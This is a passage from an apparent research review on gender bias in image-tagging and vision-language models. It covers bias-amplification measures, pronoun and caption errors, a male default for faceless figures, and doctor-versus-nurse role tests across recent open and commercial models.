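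Zhao and colleagues had reported that men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky measured separately how gender affected the keyboard predictions and how keyboards affected the gender predictions. Of the pictures showing men, 0.32% contained a keyboard, but the model predicted one in only 0.20%, so it did not predict too many keyboards for men. Of the pictures containing a keyboard, 70% showed men, but the model predicted a man in 78%. The rise therefore seems to have come from the model's gender predictions, and better keyboard detection would not have fixed it.

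Even so, the model may not have learned a stereotype about keyboards. Men's 70% share of the keyboard pictures was about the same as their share of the whole collection, so the pairing was hardly stronger than chance. The model may have predicted "man" too often overall.

To check that the new scores separate the two directions, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on COCO with the people visible, partly hidden by noise or fully masked. They trained it five times for each condition and gave 95% confidence intervals:

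| Measure | Person visible | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Gender-to-object | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Context-to-gender | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

As more of the person was hidden, the network had to infer gender from the surroundings, and context-to-gender amplification rose. Gender-to-object amplification fell because less of the person was visible to influence the object tags. The 2017 measure combined these opposite changes into a single increase, from which a reader could conclude that hiding people makes every kind of bias worse. The results for the two masks overlapped, so only the contrast between a visible and a hidden person is reasonably firm.

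Gender-to-object amplification was close to zero even with the person in full view. In these COCO pictures, the amplification was of the snowboarder-man kind.

### How much of the finding was a threshold?

A model that predicts gender outputs "man" when its score for "man" passes a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. Wang and Russakovsky examined the original COCO predictions and found that the model had labeled 75.6% of the test pictures as showing men, though only 71.2% did.

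They used a separate set of pictures to choose a new threshold that made the two shares match. This reduced amplification on the test pictures from 0.040 to 0.001 by the 2017 measure. The 2017 study's repair, which constrains gender ratios across a whole set of predictions, had reduced it only to 0.021.

A rough calculation shows how a general surplus of men could account for most of the 0.040. Suppose that men's share rose by the same 4.4 points for every object. This counts as amplification for the 86.6% of objects that appeared more often with men, and as a reduction for the rest:

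0.044 × (0.866 − 0.134) ≈ 0.032

Most of the amplification measured on COCO probably had little to do with particular objects. The surplus still matters because it consists of women whom the model labeled as men. Individual objects may also be well above or below the average of 0.001, since increases for some can cancel decreases for others.

The imSitu result is harder to explain by the choice of threshold. The model shifted cooking and serving towards women but tuning towards men, so changing a single threshold for "man" could not correct both. Jia and colleagues also found amplification in the predicted probabilities, which don't depend on a threshold.

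*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) reports a similar result from training a newer network, ResNet-50, on both collections, with a somewhat different selection of activities and objects. By the 2017 measure, average amplification was −0.006 for objects (COCO) and 0.025 for activities (imSitu), so the finding for activities has held up better than the one for objects.

Measurement choices have also inflated estimates of amplification in image generators. *Men Also Like Shopping* compared labels of the same kind in training and prediction, but the prompts people write for a generator usually differ from its training captions. When *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) used training captions word for word as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.68%. It was higher for captions that did not indicate gender, where the generator had to supply it.

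### When gender is the easier cue

Amplification seems to depend on which is easier to recognise, the person's gender or the thing the model has to tag. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, using pictures of everyday objects and animals sorted into two classes. They used inversion in place of gender. In one version of the test, they inverted 80% of the pictures in one class and 20% in the other. Inversion was easy to spot and often indicated the right class, but it had nothing to do with what the picture showed.

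Early in training, the network relied heavily on inversion and soon did well on pictures that followed the pattern and very badly on those that broke it. Amplification then declined as the network learned to recognise the pictures' contents. The researchers also swapped the tasks, so that the network had to detect inversion and the contents were the misleading cue. In that version, its early predictions were less skewed than the data.

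They then overlaid pairs of pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The network generally amplified the skew when the group picture was more visible and weakened it when the class picture was more visible.

This fits the COCO results, where the people are often small and many of the objects are easy to see, so objects influence the gender tag more than gender influences the object tags. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, gender-to-object amplification rose with the size of the person, with a correlation of 0.89. When a picture given to a doctor-nurse classifier shows a large face and no stethoscope, gender has more influence on the job tag.

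In the experiments by Hall and colleagues, amplification also depended on the size of the network. Very small networks amplified the skew most, apparently because they could learn only the easy cue. Amplification fell as networks grew, then rose again in the largest ones. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification. The setting that gave the best accuracy differed slightly from the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may not get the least amplification.

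These experiments used classifiers with two classes and two artificial groups. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, likewise found that limiting a model's complexity or stopping training early can reduce amplification, though they define it as a widened gap in error between groups. Neither study covers the several training stages of a modern vision-language model. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, notes that such work is also missing for language models. It adds that training data with the gender mix a developer wants is not enough to produce that mix in the output.

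### Newer measures

A collection can look balanced for each label alone and still be strongly skewed by gender for combinations of labels. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but pictures of someone unloading things indoors show more women than men, often with laundry or dishes. *Men Also Do Laundry* therefore measures amplification for combinations of labels as well as single ones.

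The measure also ignores the signs of the differences, so increases and decreases cannot cancel. On a version of imSitu with the genders balanced for each label, average context-to-gender amplification for single labels was 0.007 with signs and 0.119 without them. The larger figure shows that the model changed many pairings, but it counts a weakened stereotype the same as a strengthened one. It also probably includes some chance variation that would cancel if the signs were kept.

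Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, measure how predictable one label is from another. For the context-to-gender direction, they train a small extra model to predict people's true gender from the true object labels, and call its accuracy or a similar score Ψᴰ, for the data. They train another to predict the tagging model's gender tags from the same object labels, which gives Ψᴹ, for the model. Before the comparison, they add random errors to the true labels to match the tagging model's accuracy. The result is

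DPA = (Ψᴹ − Ψᴰ) ÷ (Ψᴹ + Ψᴰ)

which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the objects predict the model's gender tags better than they predict the true ones. The gender-to-role version swaps gender and objects.

Tokas and colleagues repeated the masking test with a newer kind of network, a vision transformer. On ordinary COCO pictures, both DPA and Wang and Russakovsky's context-to-gender score rose as more of the person was covered. On 6,156 pictures in which each of 12 objects appeared equally often with men and women, Wang and Russakovsky's score stayed at zero, while DPA rose from 0.023 with the person visible to 0.104 with a rectangle over them. Balancing the 12 objects had left other gender cues in the pictures, such as the skis and ski poles that the network used to decide the person's gender in one example.

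DPA gives only one total for each direction, so it cannot show whether the problem is with cooking or with keyboards. It also counts unequal group sizes as bias. If a company hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants, the hiring rate is 25% for both. Wang and Russakovsky's measure shows no bias in this data, but DPA does because the company hired more men than women. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older measure for cases like this.

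All of these scores count labels, which is a problem for captions. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) points out that "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" contain the same gender word and the same object, so a measure that only counts words gives them the same score.

### When a model's tags become training data

Amplification can build up if people post a model's tags online and developers train the next model on them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate model tags every one "nurse", so the next model learns from a collection in which an even smaller share of the women are tagged "doctor". A model that tagged a random two-thirds of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would keep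 the proportions the same.

They simulated the loop on imSitu, using activities in which women were 60% to 80% of the people. Women made up 70% of the people in this data, but 90% in the first model's predictions. In each round, the researchers added 5,000 newly labelled pictures and retrained the model. After 16 rounds, the predicted share of women was 95% when the model had labelled half of the new pictures, and 97% when it had labelled 80% of them. Activities that began with more men became more skewed towards men.

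Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on the damage, assuming that a model's skew never exceeds that of its training data by more than some amount δ. If people label m new pictures in each round and the model labels k, the total amplification is at most

[(m + k) ÷ m] × δ

When the model labels half of the new pictures, the limit is twice δ. For these imSitu activities, δ was about 20 points, so the limit was about 40 points above the original 70%. That is more than 100%, so the limit rules out nothing. The loop did much less harm when the first model amplified the skew only a little. In a simpler test, where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, even though the model labelled 80% of the new pictures.

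## Do current models still use the wrong gender word?

Recent open models seldom use the wrong gender word for clear photographs of one person. They make many more mistakes when a test forces them to choose between "his" and "her". When the person's gender isn't visible and the models have to give an answer, they usually guess "male", even for jobs held mostly by women.

### Clear pictures

Xiang and colleagues asked six vision-language models to describe COCO photographs in one sentence each. The models are all free to download, and their release dates range from 2023 (Qwen-VL) to 2025 (InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL). The photographs showed 1,065 men and 1,065 women, with one person in each.

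Idefics3 did worst, using the wrong gender word for 19 of the women (1.8%) and one of the men (0.1%). Qwen-VL used the wrong word for 11 women and one man. The other four models each made at most 11 mistakes, split fairly evenly between women and men. Two of the six models therefore still err mainly on women, as the older captioning models did, but far less often than the 2018 baseline, which described 34% of women as men.

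The 2018 and 2026 figures come from different kinds of pictures. Xiang and colleagues kept a photograph only if it showed exactly one person, its captions agreed on the person's gender, and annotators who looked at the picture gave the same answer. The 2018 test set also included people who were small, partly hidden or hard to make out. Clearer pictures can explain only part of the improvement, because the 2018 baseline used the right word for only 63% of women even when at least four of the five captions mentioned gender.

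Some newer models also write neutral captions much more often than the 2018 baseline, which affects the comparison because neither study counted them as errors. The baseline named a gender in about 80% of its captions, compared with 21% for Phi-3.5, 55% for InternVL3.5, 73% for Idefics3, 77% for Qwen3-VL and 91% for MiniCPM.

Two results suggest that neutral wording hides few mistakes. Idefics3 named a gender for 82% of the women and got it wrong for 1.8% of all the women, so its error rate when it named a gender was about 2.2% (1.8 ÷ 82), compared with 42% for the 2018 baseline. When Xiang and colleagues put eight example captions in the prompt, all containing gender words, the share of Phi-3.5's captions that named a gender rose to 91%, but its error rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.6% for women and from zero to 0.6% for men.

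The models may also have seen the test pictures in training, since COCO has been public for more than a decade and developers often train on it. A second collection, Densely Captioned Images, offers a partial check because its photographs come from another source. No model got more than four of its 119 men or three of its 119 women wrong. But most of the models named a gender less often on these pictures. The gender they did worse on also switched for three of the six models, though there were too few mistakes for the direction of the gap to mean much.

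The gap between women and men was clearer in how often the models mentioned gender at all. On COCO, Qwen3-VL named a gender for 83% of women and 72% of men, and Idefics3 for 82% and 65%. MiniCPM and InternVL3.5 also named a gender more often for women, while Phi-3.5 did so slightly more often for men. Xiang and colleagues did not separate "person" from names like "surfer", so it is unclear whether the models used "surfer" more often for men than for women, as people do.

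### Choosing between "his" and "her"

A model can avoid gender in a caption but not in a pronoun test. *VisoGender* has 690 pictures of people in 23 occupations, each paired with a sentence in which the model must fill in the worker's pronoun. If the picture shows only the worker, the sentence links them to an object, as in "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". If it shows a second person, the sentence links the worker to that person, as in "the doctor and his/her patient".

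Xiang and colleagues gave each model a picture and the opening words, such as "The doctor and". They compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word and counted the more probable word as the model's answer. They set some pictures aside as examples and tested the models on the remaining 138 one-person and 256 two-person pictures. The table shows how often each model was wrong when its prompt contained no examples.

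| Model | Captions: men | Captions: women | Pronoun, one person: men | Pronoun, one person: women | Pronoun, two people: men | Pronoun, two people: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Idefics3 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| MiniCPM | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 46.2% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 6.2% |
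| InternVL3.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 14.6% |

In the two-person pictures, the gap ran from 45 points against women for MiniCPM to 36 points against men for Phi-3.5. Each model made 61 mistakes, but 60 of MiniCPM's were on women and 53 of Phi-3.5's were on men. A similar number of pictures seem to have been hard for each model, with MiniCPM leaning towards "his" and Phi-3.5 towards "her".

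Two-person pictures are harder because the model also has to identify which person is the doctor. If a female doctor is treating a male patient and the model favours "his", the test cannot show whether the model misread her gender or mistook the man for the doctor. The second mistake is closer to a gender-to-role error.

That problem doesn't arise with one person, but MiniCPM still preferred "his" for 19 of 69 women. In its captions it had mistaken only 0.6% of women for men, so it can apparently recognise women in clear pictures. The unusual format may explain the errors. In the captioning test the model received an instruction and could choose its own words, while here it had to continue a fragment, and Xiang and colleagues compared only two of the possible next words. When they put two randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the error rate for women fell from 27.5% to 0.6%, while the rate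 for men rose from zero to 5.5%.

### How examples in the prompt shift the errors

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. This method, called in-context learning, doesn't change the model's weights. Xiang and colleagues tested it with two to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each, or a random selection. They repeated each test five times with different examples and averaged the results.

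Examples of one gender generally made a model worse on the other. The effect was strongest for pronouns in two-person pictures:

| Model | Errors on women: no examples | Errors on women: eight male examples | Errors on men: no examples | Errors on men: eight female examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 20.0% | 85.5% | 11.1% | 18.7% |
| Phi-3.5 | 6.2% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.6% | 64.6% | 18.3% | 43.8% |

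Changing the examples in the prompt could even reverse the overall direction of a model's bias. In the one-person pictures, MiniCPM went from 27.5 points worse on women with no examples to 27.2 points worse on men with eight female examples. The result of a pronoun test with one fixed prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

The gender mix of the examples affected captions much less. With eight examples, Phi-3.5 used the wrong gender word for 2.3% of women when the examples showed men and 0.8% when they showed women. Qwen3-VL's captions showed no such effect. The mix also made no real difference when the models answered questions about a picture, such as whether someone was sitting or standing. Answers to these questions rarely need a gender word.

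Developers may skew their examples unintentionally. A common way to choose examples is to search a collection for the pictures most similar to the new one. Xiang and colleagues searched a collection of 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, so the search returned mostly men, and for some models the captions were about as skewed as with male examples alone. Searching a balanced collection helped, but it can still return several men in a row, and three models still did worse than with a balanced set of examples.

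### Figures whose gender is hidden

All of those pictures have a right answer, but many real photographs show people from behind, at a distance or in protective clothing, and a tagging system then has to use a neutral word or guess. Arnau Marin-Llobet, Simon Henniger and Mahzarin Banaji studied such cases in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for most occupations. A person checked every picture and removed any with visible signs of gender.

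The researchers showed the pictures to four open models: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5. When they asked what the person was doing, all except LLaVA almost always gave a gender-neutral description. LLaVA used male words for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners.

The researchers then asked for a one-word answer to the question "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for nine of the occupations, next to women's share of each job in the United States.

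| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
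| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Women hold 92% of US hairdressing jobs, but the models called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male. Results for nurses were mixed, and makeup artist was the only job for which every model answered mostly "female". No model answered "female" more often than "male" for any job that is mostly male.

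These answers are not errors in the way a wrong caption is, since nobody can say what gender a faceless figure is. They show which gender a model favors when it has to choose. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the question as a controlled probe, not a picture of everyday use. LLaVA, for example, used female words for 27% of the hairdressers and male words for 8% in its own descriptions, but called 97% of the same figures male when it had to choose.

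The wording may have added to the skew, because the question named "male" first and language models sometimes favour the first option. Repeating the test with the order reversed would be useful. The generated figures may also have had subtly masculine builds or clothes that the checker missed. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs and got similar answers, but only for construction workers and for a group that mixed nurses with doctors. They had about ten pictures of each, and none of hairdressers or babysitters.

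### Female associations inside the models

A model might call a florist male because it has no female association with florists, or because it has one that does not show up in its answer. To find out which, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which measures whether the model's internal representation of a picture is closer to female or male words.

The vectors for the patches of a picture change as they pass through the model's layers. At a chosen layer, the researchers convert each patch's vector into a form that they can compare with the model's vectors for words. They then find the k nearest words in a balanced list that includes "woman", "mother", "man" and "father", and calculate

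LALS = (1/k) × Σᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one, and k is normally 20. If 14 of the 20 nearest words are female and 6 are male, the patch scores (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

The measure passed some basic checks. Pictures without people scored close to zero. Adding a man to a kitchen scene produced negative scores where he stood, and adding a woman produced positive ones. Shuffling the "male" and "female" labels on the words removed 98% of the signal.

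On the faceless figures, the occupations fell into three groups. For firefighters and construction workers, the score was male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it was strongly female in the middle layers and weakened later, but stayed female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it was less strongly female in the middle layers, then fell sharply near the output and sometimes turned male. No job had a male score inside the model followed by mostly "female" answers.

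Two experiments on Qwen2-VL tested whether the female signal in the middle layers affects the answer. In one, the researchers took the direction that separates female words from male words and removed it from the patch vectors at layer 16:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is a patch's vector, d is the gender direction with length one, and h · d measures how far h points along d. The share of nurses that the model called female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. In the other experiment, the researchers added a female direction for three jobs in the third group. They had derived this direction from pictures in which men and women were visible. The share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

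These results are fairly good evidence that the model uses the signal, though each job had only 20 or 30 pictures. They don't show that the fading in the late layers turns the answers male. The patches and the answer are at different positions in the model, and the information used for the answer may already have been copied from the patches before the late layers. Adding the female direction in those layers did not change the answers, which fits this explanation. But the vectors there are also several times larger, so the same addition is weaker relative to them.

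The fading seems to depend on the picture. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL only job names such as nurse, florist and librarian, the female association grew stronger towards the output. Visual details also influenced the score, just as they influence the gender word in the snowboarder-man error. A pink hat roughly halved the male score for construction workers, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue scrubs.

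### A general male default

Role stereotypes alone cannot explain these answers, because models that simply matched jobs to genders would call hairdressers and babysitters female. The models seem to combine a general lean towards "male" for any unclear figure with an association for the particular job, which strengthens or weakens that lean. The job association usually outweighs the lean for makeup artists, but seldom for hairdressers.

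Job stereotypes and a uniform male default don't explain every result, even together. Qwen2-VL called 37% of the faceless pilots female but only 12% of the hairdressers. Details of the pictures probably matter too.

The lean toward "male" can also override a stereotype the model has stated. Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list the visible cues before guessing the gender of a florist. It wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male". This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

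The source of the default is still unknown. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that a surplus of men in the training data is enough to explain it, because the pictures of some of these jobs are not mostly of men. But the models may have learned the default from pictures in which the person's gender is hard to see. COCO's annotators often wrote "man" for such people, and the models may have learned to do the same whatever the job. Nobody has tested this on the four models.

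Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite social psychology research showing that people, too, tend to picture a generic person as male, and that stereotypes of a nation mostly resemble stereotypes of its men. Caption writers may have passed this tendency on to the models, though the similarity alone doesn't prove it.

Phi-3.5 leaned the other way in the pronoun test, making most of its mistakes by choosing "her" for men. The test used clear photographs and a different kind of question, so this result doesn't contradict the results for faceless figures, but it is evidence against assuming that vision-language models in general default to "male".

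The two studies together tested ten open models, most of them small, with around 7 or 8 billion weights. No one appears to have published comparable tests of gender words for the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

The closest evidence on commercial systems comes from generating images rather than describing them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image on prompts that did not mention gender. OpenAI's generator produced over 90% men for "a human being" and "an individual", but 72.5% women for "someone". Google's produced mostly women for every wording. Marin-Llobet and colleagues appear to have used the same Google generator for their faceless figures, so a male bias in the generator is less likely to explain the "male" answers. However, the results could differ for prompts that name a job and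 hide the face.

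## Do current models still guess a person's job from their gender?

When they must choose between two jobs, vision-language models tend to give different answers for men and women in the same scene. In the largest test, the average effect is a few percentage points, but for some pairs of jobs, such as dentist and dental hygienist, it can exceed 30 points. Some recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, usually choose "cannot tell" when that is an option.

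### The same scene with a different person

Parallel images are the best way to detect when a model guesses a person's role from their gender. If two pictures show the same scrubs and corridor, and the model answers "doctor" for one and "nurse" for the other, the difference must come from the person's appearance.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a photograph's setting affects a model's answers. The researchers edited only the faces in real photographs of people at work, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick a salary band for each person, and compared its answers with those for ordinary photographs from *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Their measure is zero when a group's answers match the overall pattern. It was 4.2 for women and 4.7 for men with the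 edited faces, and 7.5 and 11.7 with the ordinary photographs. The two collections cover slightly different jobs, which may explain part of the difference.

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran what seems to be the first direct doctor-or-nurse test of such models. They wanted to know whether the models share people's tendency, called role incredulity, to assume that a woman at work has a subordinate or caring job. Their set of parallel images, PAIRS, includes 20 workplace scenes that could each show either of two jobs, one held mostly by men and one mostly by women. They used the image generator Midjourney to make four versions of each scene, with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, and checked by hand that the rest of the picture stayed nearly the same.

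They showed the pictures to four open models: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. For each picture they asked three times whether the person had one job or the other, adding "Choose only one". This gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women per model. An answer scored 1 for the job held mostly by men, −1 for the job held mostly by women, and 0 for a refusal or some other job. They averaged the scores for each gender. For example, if 70 of the answers about men named the mostly male job, 40 named the mostly female job and 10 were refusals, the men's score would be (70 − 40) ÷ 120 = 0.25.

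All four models scored significantly higher for men than for women (p < 0.05 for each). All four tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. The models also had a strong tendency to call a man with a headset a systems administrator and a woman with one a receptionist, and to call a man standing in a restaurant the manager and a woman a server.

The overall gap is better supported than these examples. Each model gave only six answers per gender for each scene, and Fraser and Kiritchenko warn that the statistics for single scenes are not robust. The generated versions also differ in small details. Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that a model whose bias grew because of such details would have a problem anyway. That is fair, but it would be a different problem from guessing a person's job from their gender. Random details are unlikely to have pushed four models the same way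 across 20 scenes, though Midjourney could have added stereotyped details that the manual check missed.

### What would an unbiased answer be?

Fraser and Kiritchenko count two kinds of answer as unbiased. The model may refuse to choose because the picture does not settle the question, or it may choose a job from a cue such as clothing, provided that it gives the same answer for all four versions. A model that called everyone in scrubs a nurse would count as unbiased, even if it was often wrong. The four models seldom refused (0% to 14% of the time), but the instruction to choose only one made refusals less likely.

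One objection is that gender is real evidence about a person's job, so a model that has to guess should use it. Girrbach and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants*, give women's share of registered nurses in the United States as 87%. Suppose that a hospital has 200 nurses and 100 doctors, all in scrubs, and that women are 87% of the nurses and 40% of the doctors:

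| | Nurses | Doctors | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 174 | 40 | Nurse |
| Men | 26 | 60 | Doctor |

A model that makes the best guess for each gender correctly labels 234 of the 300 people, or 78%. A model that ignores gender and always answers "nurse" correctly labels 200, or 67%. In this example, using gender improves accuracy by 11 percentage points.

However, when the picture is ambiguous, the more accurate model is wrong about all 40 female doctors and all 26 male nurses, and right about every male doctor and female nurse. The model that ignores gender is wrong about every doctor, male or female. Using the occupational shares therefore reduces the number of errors, but all the remaining errors fall on people whose job is unusual for their gender.

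The objection also depends on the proportions. If the hospital had 500 nurses, 65 of them would be men, compared with 60 male doctors. The best guess would then be "nurse" for everyone, and a model that changed its answer with gender would be less accurate. National shares may also be a poor guide to a given collection of photographs, such as pictures from a surgeons' conference. A tagging system rarely has to guess, since "a person in scrubs" is true of everybody in the example.

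### Larger tests

In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 177 jobs. They generated pictures of a man or woman in each job, used an editing program to change the person's gender, and kept 5,924 of the resulting pairs. Each question offered the intended job and a similar one held mostly by the other gender, such as chief executive and executive secretary. Unlike those in PAIRS, these questions have a correct answer, so the test measures accuracy as well as bias.

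For a job m held mostly by men and a job f held mostly by women, the bias is

B = ½ × {[P(m | man) − P(m | woman)] − [P(f | man) − P(f | woman)]}

The first bracket uses pictures of job m and the second uses pictures of job f. Suppose a model gives "dentist" a probability of 80% for male dentists and 60% for female ones, and gives "dental hygienist" 65% for male hygienists and 75% for female ones. Then B = ½ × [20 − (−10)] = 15 points.

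Across 15 open models, the average size of B was 3.09 points overall and 9.25 points for each model's 50 most biased pairs of jobs. When the questions also named the person's gender, the most biased pairs included dentist and dental hygienist (37 points), chief executive and executive secretary (34), and surgeon and surgical technologist (31).

The overall average understates the effect in models that could do the task. Several models nearly always chose the option in the same position, whatever the picture showed, so gender could have little effect on their answers. The table shows results for seven of the 15 models, tested with questions that did not mention gender.

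| Model | Accuracy | Change in accuracy when the options swap places (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 95.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 55.4% | 86.4 | 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.6% | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.4% | 24.0 | 4.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.7% | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78.1% | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| RLHF-V | 71.3% | 19.0 | 10.5 |

Only the last five models changed in accuracy by less than 25 points when the options swapped places, and their average bias was 6.2 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. Part of that trend probably reflects the weaker models' tendency to choose an answer by its position.

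The researchers also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, on ten of the pairs that had produced the most bias in open models. Both showed bias, and Gemini's was nearly three times as large as GPT-4o's. Because the pairs were chosen this way, the results are weak evidence of how either model would do on ordinary pairs.

The models' biases broadly followed the US workforce, with an average correlation of 0.68 between the bias for a job and the job's gender mix. This fits the view that models learn real imbalances from their training data. But a correlation doesn't measure how large the biases are, so the models could still give gender more weight than those imbalances justify. Some jobs were exceptions, such as financial manager. Women hold most of these jobs in the United States, but in eight of ten comparisons InstructBLIP treated the job as more masculine than one held mostly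 by men.

Some of the stereotyping seems to come from the language model and not from the pictures. Xiao and colleagues greyed out the person and mentioned gender only in the question. Across jobs, the bias in this test correlated at 0.77 with the bias when only the picture showed gender. The biases of the CLIP-type encoders inside the models correlated at only 0.26 with those of the complete models. Removing gender associations from the vision encoder alone might therefore leave much of the stereotyping.

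Girrbach and colleagues used real photographs instead. They collected 5,000 pictures of adults, balanced by gender, and used another model to screen out those that suggested a job. They asked 22 open models questions about 40 jobs, to be answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and compared the probability of "yes" for women and men. The models linked women most strongly with jobs such as nurse, secretary and receptionist, and men with jobs such as construction worker and carpenter.

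The gender difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) for more than 80% of the jobs in three InternVL2 models and for 78% in Bunny-8B, but for fewer than 40% in most of the LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models. These percentages don't show how large the differences were, and with so many pictures, even a small difference can be significant. The photographs of women and men also weren't matched, so differences in clothing may have contributed to the results.

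### Recent models and the option not to answer

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) is the newest test that includes a doctor-or-nurse question, and it lets models decline to choose. It gave eight models 1,505 real photographs cropped to the face, with multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare. One set of options was "Nurse", "Doctor" and "Cannot tell". When a face could not support an answer, only "Cannot tell" counted as correct.

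| Model | Answers without evidence | Largest gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 |
| InternVL3 | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.1% | 11.7 |
| CogVLM | 30.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the test, almost always declined to guess. Qwen3-VL guessed more than twice as often as the older Qwen2.5-VL, so newer models are not always more careful. GPT-5.2 also seems to have declined too often. It gave the expected answer to only 77.1% of all the multiple-choice questions, and because it seldom guessed from faces, most of its mistakes were probably on questions whose text contained the answer.

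The last column compares how often a model gave any unsupported answer for different groups, including racial and age groups, regardless of what the answer was. A model that tagged every man "doctor" and every woman "nurse" would have a gap of zero. Llama's gap of 0.7 points is therefore not evidence that it treats men and women alike. The figures also combine job questions with others, such as whether someone looks ill or threatening, so they don't show how often each model made the doctor-nurse error.

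Gender can still influence a model's other judgments when the model declines to name a job. Chen and colleagues used edited photographs that include doctors and nurses, but their questions concern income, education and safety. When models had to choose which of two versions of the same person earned more, they tended to pick the man. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Llama 3.2 also put men in higher salary bands on average, even though the question stated the job, and GPT-5 had the largest gap. For education, the direction of the difference varied by model. These results concern the status a model gives a person within a job, which is related to role incredulity but is different from tagging the wrong job.

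### Matching faces to job titles

Several audits from 2025 measure how closely a model associates job titles with faces alone, without any workplace context. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested four CLIP-type models on 33 healthcare roles. Each model ranked faces by their similarity to a phrase such as "Photo of a nurse", and the study examined the top 100 for each role. Men made up 1% to 10% of the faces for "nurse", depending on the model, and up to 93% for "cardiologist". For "surgeon", the average was 68% men, but one model returned 51%.

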